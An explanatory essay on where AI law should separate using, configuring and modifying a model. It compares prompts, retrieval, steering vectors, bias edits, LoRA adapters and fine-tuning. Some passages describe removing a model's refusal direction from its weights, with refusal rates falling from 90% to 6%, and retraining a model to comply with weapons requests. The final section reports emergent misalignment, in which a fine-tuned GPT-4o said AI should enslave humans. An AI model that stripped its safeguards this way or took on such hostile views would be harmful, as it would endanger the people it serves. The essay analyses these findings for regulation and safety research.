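# Where regulation should draw the line between running, configuring and modifying an AI model

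## Running, configuring and modifying a model

A large language model is software that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Most organisations start from a model that somebody else trained, and many then change it to suit their needs. Laws on AI tend to put their heaviest duties on the model's developer, so lawmakers need a way to tell whether someone who changes an existing model has only used it, or has made a new model and should answer for it as a developer would.

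Running a model means giving it an input and collecting the output. Configuring it means choosing the instructions, settings and other software that go with it. Modifying it means changing the model itself. People do not yet agree on what counts as part of the model, and these definitions only help if they do.

### Inside a model

The core of a language model is a very long list of stored numbers, its weights, which engineers also call parameters. The weights sit in layers. Each layer takes in some numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results, which become the input to the next layer. In many models a layer also adds a bias term, a stored constant that goes into the output whatever the input was. (This has nothing to do with bias in the sense of prejudice.)

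A toy layer with a weight of 2 and a bias term of 1 computes 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 for an input of 3, and 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 for an input of 5. The weight and bias term are stored, so they are the same both times. The 7 and the 11 are activations, temporary numbers that exist only while the model processes a particular input. Real layers involve other operations too, but the same distinction applies.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, from the input to a prediction of the next token. Writing a paragraph takes roughly one forward pass per token. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers. Between layers, this model represents each token as a list of 8,192 activations.

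Training sets a model's weights. The training software takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real token more likely. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 graphics processors. Developers then usually train the model further on much smaller sets of chosen examples, which turns it from a predictor of web text into an assistant that follows instructions. Further training of a trained model is called fine-tuning, whether the original developer or someone else does it, though laws differ on what else the word covers.

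Inference is the use of a trained model. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, and only the activations change from one input to the next. Some systems, however, keep learning while people use them.

### The model and the system around it

In addition to a model's weights, a chatbot needs a screen to type into, software to pass text between the user and the model, and usually some filters and standing instructions. The whole assembly is usually called an AI system, and the model is one component of it.

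The distinction is poorly defined. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which described a model only by its relation to a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, meaning the exact plan by which the parameters turn inputs into outputs. A system, in their proposal, consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

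Sun and colleagues then sorted the parts of a typical chatbot by asking whether each is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. Weights pass both tests. Activations fail because they vanish after each computation. A system prompt (the standing instructions) and a database of documents that the system searches fail because they are text. The temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is, also fails. Filters are a mixed case, since some are simple rules and others are small trained models. An adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed, counts as part of the model.

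Companies do not follow this usage consistently. They often sell a model with filters and a system prompt, and call the whole bundle a model. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but a "System Card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters that belong to the product.

The boundary can decide whether a legal remedy addresses the problem. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found no proper legal basis for using personal data in training. The order applied to the system, although this part of the complaint was about the model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, but did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training.

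### Who does what, and why the line matters

The upstream developer is the organisation that first trained and released the model. A downstream modifier is anyone else who changes it. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. A host, such as Hugging Face or Amazon Bedrock, stores models for others to download or runs them on its own computers for customers. One company can have several of these roles at once.

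There are many downstream modifiers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reported that Hugging Face alone held more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. The paper defines a downstream developer very broadly, as anyone who fine-tunes another actor's model or changes it by other means, including prompting techniques and outside software that structures the model's work. Under the definition from Sun and colleagues, prompting and outside software do not change the model at all. Both definitions are reasonable for their purposes, but the choice between them would greatly change who a statute covers.

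In the European Commission's online text, *Article 3* of the *EU AI Act* (2024) defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A downstream provider builds an AI system that includes a model, which may well be someone else's. The law firm Freshfields explains that whoever develops a model and places it on the market is the provider even if the files sit in another party's repository, so hosting alone does not make a company the provider.

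So a firm that builds a product on somebody else's model is already the provider of a system. Its changes may also make it the provider of a new model, in which case it has to document that model and give information to those who build on it. For models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, the provider must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and protect it against cyberattack. Similarly, under product liability law, a large enough change to a product can make the modifier liable for damage as though it had manufactured the product.

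The Act's preamble mentions that developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act does not specify what kind of modification has that effect, as the law firm Orrick noted in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission has since offered a threshold of one-third of the original training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Union also amended the Act in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, to make it simpler to apply.

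If regulation counts small changes as modification, thousands of firms take on duties that they may be unable to meet, since a modifier often knows little about how the upstream developer built the model. If only very large changes count, a modifier can undo the upstream developer's safety work without taking on any duties. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model trained to refuse requests for help with acquiring chemical weapons, which a modifier might retrain to comply. The problem is more serious for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it.

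Leaving the weights unchanged does not necessarily protect a firm from liability. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that its ability to write sexual content came from that model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at what the developers had done around the model, including their changes to the system prompt and their safety settings. The developers have appealed.

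### One firm and six changes

One example lets us compare the legal tests. A firm that sells a customer-service assistant downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which its upstream developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The firm wants the model to answer questions about its products accurately and in a more cautious tone, and it considers six changes.

1. The firm writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that its software places in front of every conversation. The instruction is ordinary text, and deleting it brings back the original behaviour.
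2. The firm adds document retrieval, so that for each question its software searches the product manuals and pastes the most relevant passages into the model's input. The answers can then draw on those passages, although the weights contain nothing new.
3. The firm computes a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, by comparing the model's activations on cautious and careless answers and taking the difference. While the model runs, software adds this list to the activations at one layer, and the file of weights stays as it was.
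4. The firm opens the file of weights and edits the bias term in one layer, so that the layer adds a slightly different constant every time it runs. It does no training and leaves every other number alone.
5. The firm trains a LoRA adapter, the commonest kind of adapter, on 100 million tokens of its own manuals and correspondence, while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter is a separate file, which the firm can load with the model or leave out.
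6. The firm carries out full fine-tuning, continuing the training on its own data with all 70 billion weights free to move. The result is a complete new set of weights, as large as the first.

Apertus matches the example in size and amount of training data, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed all bias terms from its design. A firm that wanted to make the fourth change to Apertus would therefore have to add a bias term first.

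The two ends of this list are easy to describe in everyday language. A firm that writes a system prompt is using the model, and hardly anyone would say it had built a new one. A firm that retrains all 70 billion weights has modified the model by anyone's definition, though people would still argue about whether the result is a new model.

The cases between running and modifying a model are harder to describe in ordinary terms. Retrieval can transform what the assistant says about a product overnight without changing the model, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether the documents are even part of the system. An engineer can truthfully tell a regulator that the LoRA adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and was trained on only one token for every 150,000 used in the original training. Sun and colleagues would still count the adapter as a change to the model, because it consists of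 trained parameters and does nothing on its own.

Legal scholars have tried to sort the cases by importance instead. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg classify system prompts, retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. They classify heavier fine-tuning as substantial, along with jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards, often with only a cleverly worded prompt). This matches people's concerns better than counting altered weights does. But Sun and colleagues fairly object that it shifts the dispute to what counts as "substantial". They do not claim to have settled the matter either, since they define what the model is but not how much change makes a new one.

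The steering vector and the edited bias term are the hardest pair. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes steering as a change to the activations during a forward pass while the parameters stay fixed, which sounds like configuration. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same technique as adding "a learned bias" to the activations, which sounds more like editing the model. Sun and colleagues did not include steering vectors among the parts they sorted, and their two tests do not clearly classify them. A vector that the firm ships with its product and applies on every pass is presumably a component. Whether it is a trained parameter seems to depend on how it was made, because a firm can get one by averaging and subtraction, as in the example, or by the same kind of optimisation that sets the weights.

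The bias edit changes the stored file, but in a model as wide as Apertus it would change at most 8,192 numbers in that layer's main output, or about one in every 8.5 million numbers in the file. It can have exactly the same effect as steering. In the toy layer, adding 4 to the activation at run time turns an output of 7 into 11, and so does raising the stored bias term from 1 to 5. Because the layer's output is the same in both cases, any reason for treating steering as a setting and the bias edit as a modification has to come from something else.

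## How the same change can be a setting, an add-on file or new weights

The toy layer had a single weight and a single bias term. A real layer takes a list of activations x, multiplies it by a grid of weights W (a matrix) and adds a list of bias terms b, so its output is h = Wx + b. Steering adds one more fixed list, s. Since the order of addition makes no difference,

(Wx + b) + s = Wx + (b + s).

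The left side describes software that adds a steering vector while the model runs, and the right side describes a model with edited bias terms and no steering software. Both give the same h for every x, so the rest of the model, which works from h, makes the same predictions.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to other techniques. In its scheme, steering changes only b, a LoRA adapter changes only W, and ordinary fine-tuning can change both. The paper describes all of these as "dynamic weight updates" and, just as accurately, as shifts in the activations.

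### When steering equals a bias edit

One published intervention exists in several forms. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in the activations of Meta's LLaMA models that separated true answers from false ones. Pushing the activations along those directions while the model wrote doubled one model's score on a test of truthfulness. They applied the push at a few dozen attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. At each head, they added the push v to the head's output a just before the layer multiplied the sum by a matrix Q. Since Q(a + v) = Qa + Qv, and Qv is the same every time, an engineer can compute Qv once and store it as a bias term.

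The team's code repository, *honest_llama*, contains software that shifts the model's activations at run time. In July 2023 the team added a link to a complete Llama 2 model with the shifts stored as bias terms. In January 2024 a contributor copied those bias terms into an add-on file of about 0.14 megabytes, roughly a hundred-thousandth the size of the full model. A regulator who went by form alone would classify the same change as a runtime setting in the first case, a new model in the second and an add-on file in the third.

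These versions are close but not identical. According to the repository's notes, the stored bias terms also act on the user's prompt, whereas the original method shifts only the tokens that the model writes in reply. An ordinary bias term has one value and is added at every position in the text, so steering can match it exactly only if it also applies at every position. Researchers usually apply steering at every position of the input, according to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025). *Latent Harness* (2026) describes more flexible software, which can shift the prompt, the reply or both, and can change the strength of the shift while the model is serving users.

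The model also needs a bias term in the right place. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models have dropped bias terms. Apertus has also dropped them. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is true of the layer they describe because it has no bias term. An engineer can add one to the design, as storing the shifts in Llama 2 requires. But this changes the architecture as well as the parameters, and Sun and colleagues count both as part of the model.

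The last condition is that the shift must be constant. Given inputs of 3, 4 and 5, the toy layer, with its weight of 2 and bias term of 1, outputs 7, 9 and 11. If the steering software adds 4 only when the output is below 10, the outputs become 11, 13 and 11. No choice of weight and bias term produces that pattern, because the outputs of such a layer always lie on a straight line. Engineers use this kind of conditional steering. A post on the forum LessWrong, *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, describes a classifier that separates honest from dishonest activations in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which lets the software intervene selectively.

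Steering that depends on the input can still fit into the weights if the dependence is simple enough. Suppose an engineer wants to delete the first of a layer's two outputs. The amount to subtract varies with the input, but setting the first row of W to zero (and the first bias term, if there is one) deletes the output every time. Glass and colleagues show that, more generally, replacing W with W − ddᵀW removes a direction d of length 1 from the output. People have used this edit to stop models from refusing harmful requests. *WAQS* (2026) extends the idea to a more flexible kind of steering, whose correction also folds into the weights because it is a matrix times the activations plus a constant. The software has to compute more complicated corrections afresh at each token.

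### Adapters, separate or merged

LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The adapted layer computes (W + BA)x + b. Matrix A reduces the input to a short list of numbers, and B expands that list back to full size. The length of the list is called the rank.

For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 67,108,864 numbers. LoRA at rank 16 trains 16 × 8,192 numbers in each of the matrices A and B, for a total of 262,144, or 1/256 as many.

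The software can keep the adapter in its own file and compute Wx + B(Ax), adding the adapter's output to that of the original weights. Or an engineer can multiply B by A once, add the product to W, and save the sum as a new matrix, W′. Both methods give the same output. Suppose W is the two-by-two identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns any input unchanged. Suppose also that A is the row (1, 0) and B is the column (0, 1). For an input of (3, 5), Ax is 3 and B(Ax) is (0, 3), so the sum is (3, 5) + (0, 3) = (3, 8). The merged matrix W′ has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and it also turns (3, 5) into (3, 8).

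Merging greatly increases the count of altered weights. Suppose the firm in the example puts a rank-16 adapter on one matrix of this size in each of its model's 80 layers. It trains about 21 million numbers, or 0.03% of the model's 70 billion. After merging, up to 5.4 billion numbers in the file, nearly 8% of the total, may differ from the original, although the model behaves the same as before the merge. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports an experiment in which a rank-one update to a small model had about 5,800 trained numbers and changed 4,358,143 entries in the model's weights.

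The difference between LoRA and steering is that BAx varies with the input, while s does not. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) therefore describe LoRA adapters as "adaptive steering vectors". They also trained ordinary steering vectors, which they call "layer-wise biases", with the same reinforcement learning they used for full fine-tuning. Whether the firm in the example computes or trains its steering vector, it ends up with 8,192 numbers to add at one layer.

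Some adapters cannot be merged into the model's existing weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes an older type that inserts small extra modules between the model's layers. If a module contains a non-linear step, such as setting negative numbers to zero, no change to an existing matrix can reproduce it for every input.

### Prompts as temporary weight updates

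A system prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged. But *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt can have the same effect on a model as a small change to its weights.

Their proof concerns the basic unit of a language model, the transformer block. The block first applies attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens into the activations of the current one. It then passes those activations through a small network that treats each token separately. The prompt can affect the current token only through the attention step. Call that step's output a without the prompt and a + δ with it. The network's first matrix would normally turn these into Wa and W(a + δ). Dherin and colleagues ask for a change ΔW that makes up for the missing prompt, so that (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). Many matrices would work. The smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared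 entries, is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This matrix is a column multiplied by a row, divided by the squared length of the vector *a*. It therefore has rank one, like a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

Suppose W is again the identity matrix and the prompt moves the activation from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Then δ is (0, 1), the squared length of a is 1, and ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The updated matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), so the block behaves as if the prompt were there. The updated matrix is also the same as the merged matrix from the LoRA example.

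The update no longer matches the prompt's effect at the next token. Suppose that token's activation is (0, 1) without the prompt, and that the prompt would move it to (1, 1) as well. The updated matrix returns (0, 1) unchanged, so it doesn't reproduce that effect. This token needs a different update, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). In general, an update that stands in for a prompt is correct only for the input it was computed from, so a model writing a paragraph would need a new one for every token.

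In real blocks the activations also bypass the small network and rejoin its output, so an exact match requires changing a bias by δ as well as making the rank-one update. Dherin and colleagues compare that extra vector to a steering vector. They checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. Goldwaser and colleagues proved a version for blocks without bias terms, which changes the scale of a normalisation step instead of a bias. They tested it on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, recomputing the weights at every token, and got nearly identical predictions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other positions in the text and to blocks deeper in the model.

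Dherin and colleagues are explicit that the computer never carries out the update, which is an alternative calculation that would have given the same output. The stored weights stay as they were, and the next conversation starts from them, so typing a prompt does not in itself modify the model. But the result undercuts any argument that a weight change must differ in kind from a prompt because of its effect on the output.

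A firm can also make the effect last, with some loss of accuracy. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) run a model on a set of examples with and without an instruction, and record the difference at each layer. They then look for the one fixed change that best fits all the examples. The vector part of that change is the average difference, and the firm in the example computes its steering vector in much the same way. The matrix part is a least-squares compromise between the updates for individual tokens.

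The toy example shows why a compromise is necessary. Adding the two updates above to W gives a matrix of all 1s, which handles both tokens correctly. But a third token with activation (1, 1), which the prompt should leave alone, comes out as (2, 2).

Mazzawi and colleagues tested their fixed changes on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Ten examples were enough for the changed model to match the prompted one at adding and multiplying short lists of numbers. The changed model scored 92.7% on translating French words into English, against 97.4% for the prompted one, and 47.6% on naming capital cities, against 79.0%. When the team stored invented facts this way, accuracy fell sharply if the questions followed a different template from the examples.

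Firms have a practical reason to want such conversions, since a long prompt takes computing time on every request. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026, *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*) fit changes to the output matrices of the attention step. On 12 classification tests, their method came close to the accuracy of putting worked examples in the prompt, with almost as little computation as running the model without them. The customer-service firm could therefore begin with a system prompt, which hardly anyone would call a modification, and later store most of its effect in the weights to save money.

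### Prefixes and generated weights

Prefix tuning falls between a prompt and an adapter. An engineer trains a short series of vectors and places them before the input, or before the activations at each layer, while the original weights stay fixed. The model processes these vectors like earlier text, but they need not correspond to any words. Twenty of them at the input of the example model would contain 163,840 numbers, fewer than a rank-16 adapter on one matrix. A prefix serves the same purpose as a system prompt, but because it consists of trained numbers, it would presumably count as part of the model under the tests from Sun and colleagues. It is not equivalent to a bias edit, because each token attends to the prefix to a different degree.

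The firm need not train the extra numbers itself. Researchers have built hypernetworks, which are networks that output weights for another network. Given a task description or a document, a hypernetwork that has already been trained can produce the A and B matrices of a LoRA adapter in one forward pass.

Skianis and Likas went further and had general-purpose AI models write the changes. They gave each of four leading models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, access to the weights of a small language model with 494 million parameters and 16 examples of a simple task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Each could inspect and overwrite any weight and run the small model up to 50 times, but the test software rejected any code that tried to train it. In the runs that Fable 5.1 finished, the edited model answered 88.5% of new questions correctly with no examples in its prompt. The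 unedited model scored 89.3% with the examples in its prompt, and a LoRA adapter trained on the same examples scored 87.9%. Fable 5.1 typically changed about 8,500 weights, or 0.002% of the model.

In 89 of the 138 runs that the researchers annotated, the editor's main strategy was to inject the shift that the examples cause in the activations, which stores steering in the weights. Many of the edits also included a detector, a hidden unit that adds the shift only when the question has a particular format. So the non-linear part of a network can sometimes hold conditional steering, which a bias term cannot. The detectors often failed when the researchers reworded the questions. Accuracy for Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%.

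### Merging and quantisation

Merging can mean folding an adapter into its base model, but it can also mean combining models that different people have trained. In the simplest method, task arithmetic, an engineer subtracts the original weights from each fine-tuned version, then adds all the differences to the original weights. If one version has raised a weight from 2.0 to 2.3 and another has lowered it to 1.9, the differences are 0.3 and −0.1, and the merged weight is 2.2. This produces a complete new set of weights without further training. However, the results are hard to predict, and Ostermann and colleagues report that combining several LoRA adapters cleanly is still difficult.

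Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, so that the model takes up less memory. The example model needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and about 35 at 4 bits, plus a little for scaling factors. The engineer divides the weights into groups and rounds each weight to one of 16 values available to its group, so nearly every number in the file changes. The aim is usually to make the model cheaper to run while keeping its behaviour the same. If regulators measured a modification by how many numbers it altered, routine quantisation would look far bigger than a bias edit that changed the model's tone.

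Rounding also weakens the identities above, which hold exactly only on paper. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so part of a small adapter may be lost when an engineer merges it into heavily quantised weights. Goldwaser and colleagues found that their updates became unstable at lower precision and had to adjust the method. A firm that claims two versions of its model are equivalent therefore needs to run both and compare the outputs.

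### Learning during use

The changes described so far either happen before anyone uses the model or do not last after it responds. In test-time training, the software adjusts some of a model's parameters using the same inputs the model has to answer.

*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) does this with bias terms alone. The software has the model answer the same mathematics problem several times and treats the most common answer as correct. It rewards the attempts that gave this answer, penalises the others, and adjusts the bias terms to make the rewarded attempts more likely. No human supplies the right answers, so if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the training reinforces the mistake. The software adds one bias vector of 3,584 numbers to each of the model's 28 layers, 100,352 in total, and leaves the model's original 7 billion or so numbers unchanged.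 After 200 training steps, the researchers froze the bias terms and tested them on 4,500 other problems, where the terms also raised accuracy.

How regulation treats the change should depend on whether the system keeps what it has learned. If it resets the bias terms after each customer's session, the change lasts about as long as a prompt. If it saves them and carries on, the model in use gradually moves away from the version the firm tested, without anyone deciding to release a new one. Someone would then have to decide which day's copy to document.

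### What does differ

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering is a method of adapting a model, like prompting, adapters and fine-tuning, although one official study does not class it as a modification. Most of the eight criteria they use to compare these methods concern how well a method works, such as how much data and computing power it needs. A regulator would find it more useful to compare properties that affect who can make a change, who receives it and who can withdraw it.

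The table gives these for the example firm. The file sizes are calculated assuming 16-bit numbers and one rank-16 adapter in each of the model's 80 layers.

| Change | Where it persists | Does the shift in activations depend on the input? | Access needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A short text | Yes | Text input | Delete the text |
| Document retrieval | A database and search software | Yes | Text input | Switch off the search |
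| Steering vector | A 16-kilobyte file and the code that adds it | No | Activations | Stop adding it |
| Bias edit | The file of weights | No | Weights | Restore the old values |
| LoRA adapter, separate | A file of about 42 megabytes | Yes | Weights, for training | Unload the file |
| LoRA adapter, merged | A complete file of 140 gigabytes | Yes | Weights | Subtract BA or restore the original |
| Full fine-tuning | A complete file of 140 gigabytes | Yes | Weights | Restore the original |

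Steering and the bias edit can compute the same function, but they differ most in persistence. Anyone who copies the edited weights file gets the new behaviour, while copying a steered model's weights without the steering code gives only the original model.

Access matters most for models that people use over the internet. A customer who can only send and receive text can write prompts and add retrieval, but cannot steer the model unless the host provides a way to. The host can do all of these things, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. The same technique may therefore be available to everyone on one model and to only one company on another.

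Small add-on files are easy to share, but they need a matching base model, so anyone who receives one knows that there is an original. A merged model runs by itself. Its user cannot unload the adapter and may not know it is there.

Whether a change can be undone depends partly on what people have kept. If the firm still has the original file, it can easily undo any of these changes on its own computers. Without the original file, someone who has the merged weights and the adapter can subtract BA to recover the original weights, apart from rounding. Completely removing a direction can't be reversed this way, because W − ddᵀW no longer contains the deleted part, and knowing d is not enough to recover it.

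A model can regain a behaviour without regaining its original weights. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of five models, which cut their average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and answers, in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The refusal rate rose to 61%, although the training had restored less than 1% of what the edit had removed from the weights. An inspector who found the edit still in place would therefore have learned little about whether the model refuses harmful requests.

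## How far small changes alter what a model can do

A regulator could judge a change by its size rather than its form, using a measure such as the number of parameters a firm trained or the computing power it used. Either measure is easier to check than a change in behaviour, but neither is much use as a proxy for it unless larger changes usually have larger effects. Researchers have tested whether they do mainly on mathematics, where software can mark the answers, and on harmful conduct, where another AI model usually marks the responses.

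### Better reasoning from very few parameters

Sinii and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning a model can get from steering vectors alone. In reinforcement learning of this kind, the model attempts a problem several times and the software reinforces whatever led to correct answers. They trained each of four small models in three ways: with a steering vector at every layer, with a rank-4 LoRA adapter, and with all the weights adjustable. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct, the vectors contained about 131,000 numbers, or one for every 61,000 weights. They raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as full fine-tuning.

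Steering also greatly improved the other three models, but they scored five to seven points lower on that test than with full fine-tuning. LoRA closed more than half of that gap. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, one model scored seven points higher with steering than with full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues suggest that changing fewer numbers protected the model from overfitting. They also tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full fine-tuning might have scored higher than steering with better settings.

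Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer numbers in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. In their method, TinyLoRA, each trained number scales a fixed random matrix, and the sum of the scaled matrices adjusts weights throughout the model. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the GSM8K score of a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91%.

The size of that gain depends on the baseline. Morris and colleagues took the figures for their comparison with full fine-tuning from another paper, in which the same model scored 88.2% before this training. From that baseline, training 13 parameters adds less than four points, and full fine-tuning adds no more. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Averaged over six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%.

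Vakada and colleagues got a similar result without any marked answers by training bias terms with a reward for agreeing with the model's own most common answer. On 500 MATH problems, this raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 45.9% to 76.7%. Full fine-tuning with the same reward reached 77.0% but trained 76,000 times as many parameters. On problems outside the training set, the bias terms raised accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9%.

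| Study and model | Test | Numbers trained | Before (%) | After (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinii and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | About 131,000 | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Sinii and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | About 131,000 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| Morris and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average of six tests | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 |
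| Morris and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average of six tests | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Vakada and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH, 500 problems | 100,352 | 45.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |

Changes of the same size can have very different effects. Vakada and colleagues built a LoRA adapter with exactly as many trained parameters as their bias terms and trained it in the same way. On LogicVista, a test of reasoning about images, the bias terms raised a model's score from 37.5% to 43.4%, while the adapter lowered it to 35.9%. They also trained the bias terms in nine layers, one layer at a time. Each layer had the same number of bias terms, but the gains differed widely. Accuracy was highest when they trained the layers where the bias terms could capture most of the training signal.

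The number of values changed depends on whether the adapter is merged into the model's weights, as it does with an ordinary LoRA adapter. TinyLoRA trains 13 numbers, but merging them can alter billions of entries in the model file.

### Bringing out an ability and adding one

A 26-byte file is too small to hold much mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed, and that training mostly changed its style, for instance by making it write out longer solutions. Sinii and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens skills already in the model, but they assume that a steering vector can only amplify what the model contains, which is close to their conclusion. The file size is better evidence because it does not depend on that assumption.

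Some of the improvement in these experiments came from sources other than better mathematics. Sinii and colleagues gave credit only for correct answers in a specified format. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, which had no training in following instructions, scored 1.1% on GSM8K, and it reached 70.4% with steering vectors. The model could likely already solve more than one school problem in a hundred, so part of the jump probably came from learning where to put the answer and when to stop. Vakada and colleagues checked their own results for similar effects. On a test about diagrams, some of the gain came from answers that the marking software could now read. On an audio test, about two-thirds of the gain came from one type of question, which involved counting speech sounds.

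They also tried majority voting, in which the untrained model answers each question many times and the software picks the most common answer. Voting scored 73.4% on the 500 MATH problems, so training added only about three points to what the firm could have achieved by running the model more often. The trained model needs only one attempt per question, however, which is much cheaper for a firm with many customers. On a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, voting reached 65.5% and the trained bias terms reached 79.5%, a difference of 14 points.

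Small changes do worse when a model has to absorb more information. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions. With 13 parameters, supervised training reached 83% and reinforcement learning 91%. With 120 parameters, they reached 84% and 95%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that a reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded, while imitation makes the model copy every detail of the example, including irrelevant ones.

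Vakada and colleagues also found a limit to what training only the bias terms can achieve. When they replaced the majority vote with the correct solutions, full fine-tuning rose from 77.0% to 87.9%, while training the bias terms stayed at around 75%. Only full fine-tuning benefited from the better information, so the near tie in the table is partly due to the poor quality of the majority-vote reward.

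The effect of small changes also depends on the model. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and that training fewer than five barely helped Llama. They note that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. Even among Qwen models, training 196 parameters gave the mathematics model less than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. The LoRA studies that Morris and colleagues review also have mixed results. One team matched full fine-tuning with rank-1 adapters, while others found that LoRA learns less or changes the model only superficially.

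The number of facts a firm can add to a model is limited by the size of the change it makes. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. A four-digit price takes a little over 13 bits, so a 13-parameter change could store the prices of at most 15 unrelated products. The 42-megabyte LoRA adapter in the running example has ample room for a price list. But even with enough room, the model may not use the facts reliably, as Mazzawi and colleagues found when questions about their invented facts followed an unfamiliar template.

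The size of a change limits how much new information it can add to a model, but it limits far less how much the change can improve the model's use of what it already knows. Regulators worried about dangerous knowledge therefore have more reason to look at the upstream developer as well as the modifier. If a model has learned most of what someone needs for a cyberattack but performs poorly when asked, a very small later change may be enough to improve its performance. None of these experiments tested that directly, and skills that software can grade automatically are the easiest to bring out this way.

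### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The experiments on conduct are more worrying because they produced effects that nobody had trained for. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for its thoughts about AI, for example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

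On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, while none of the original model's were. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. It also depended on the questions. On a broader set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6%.

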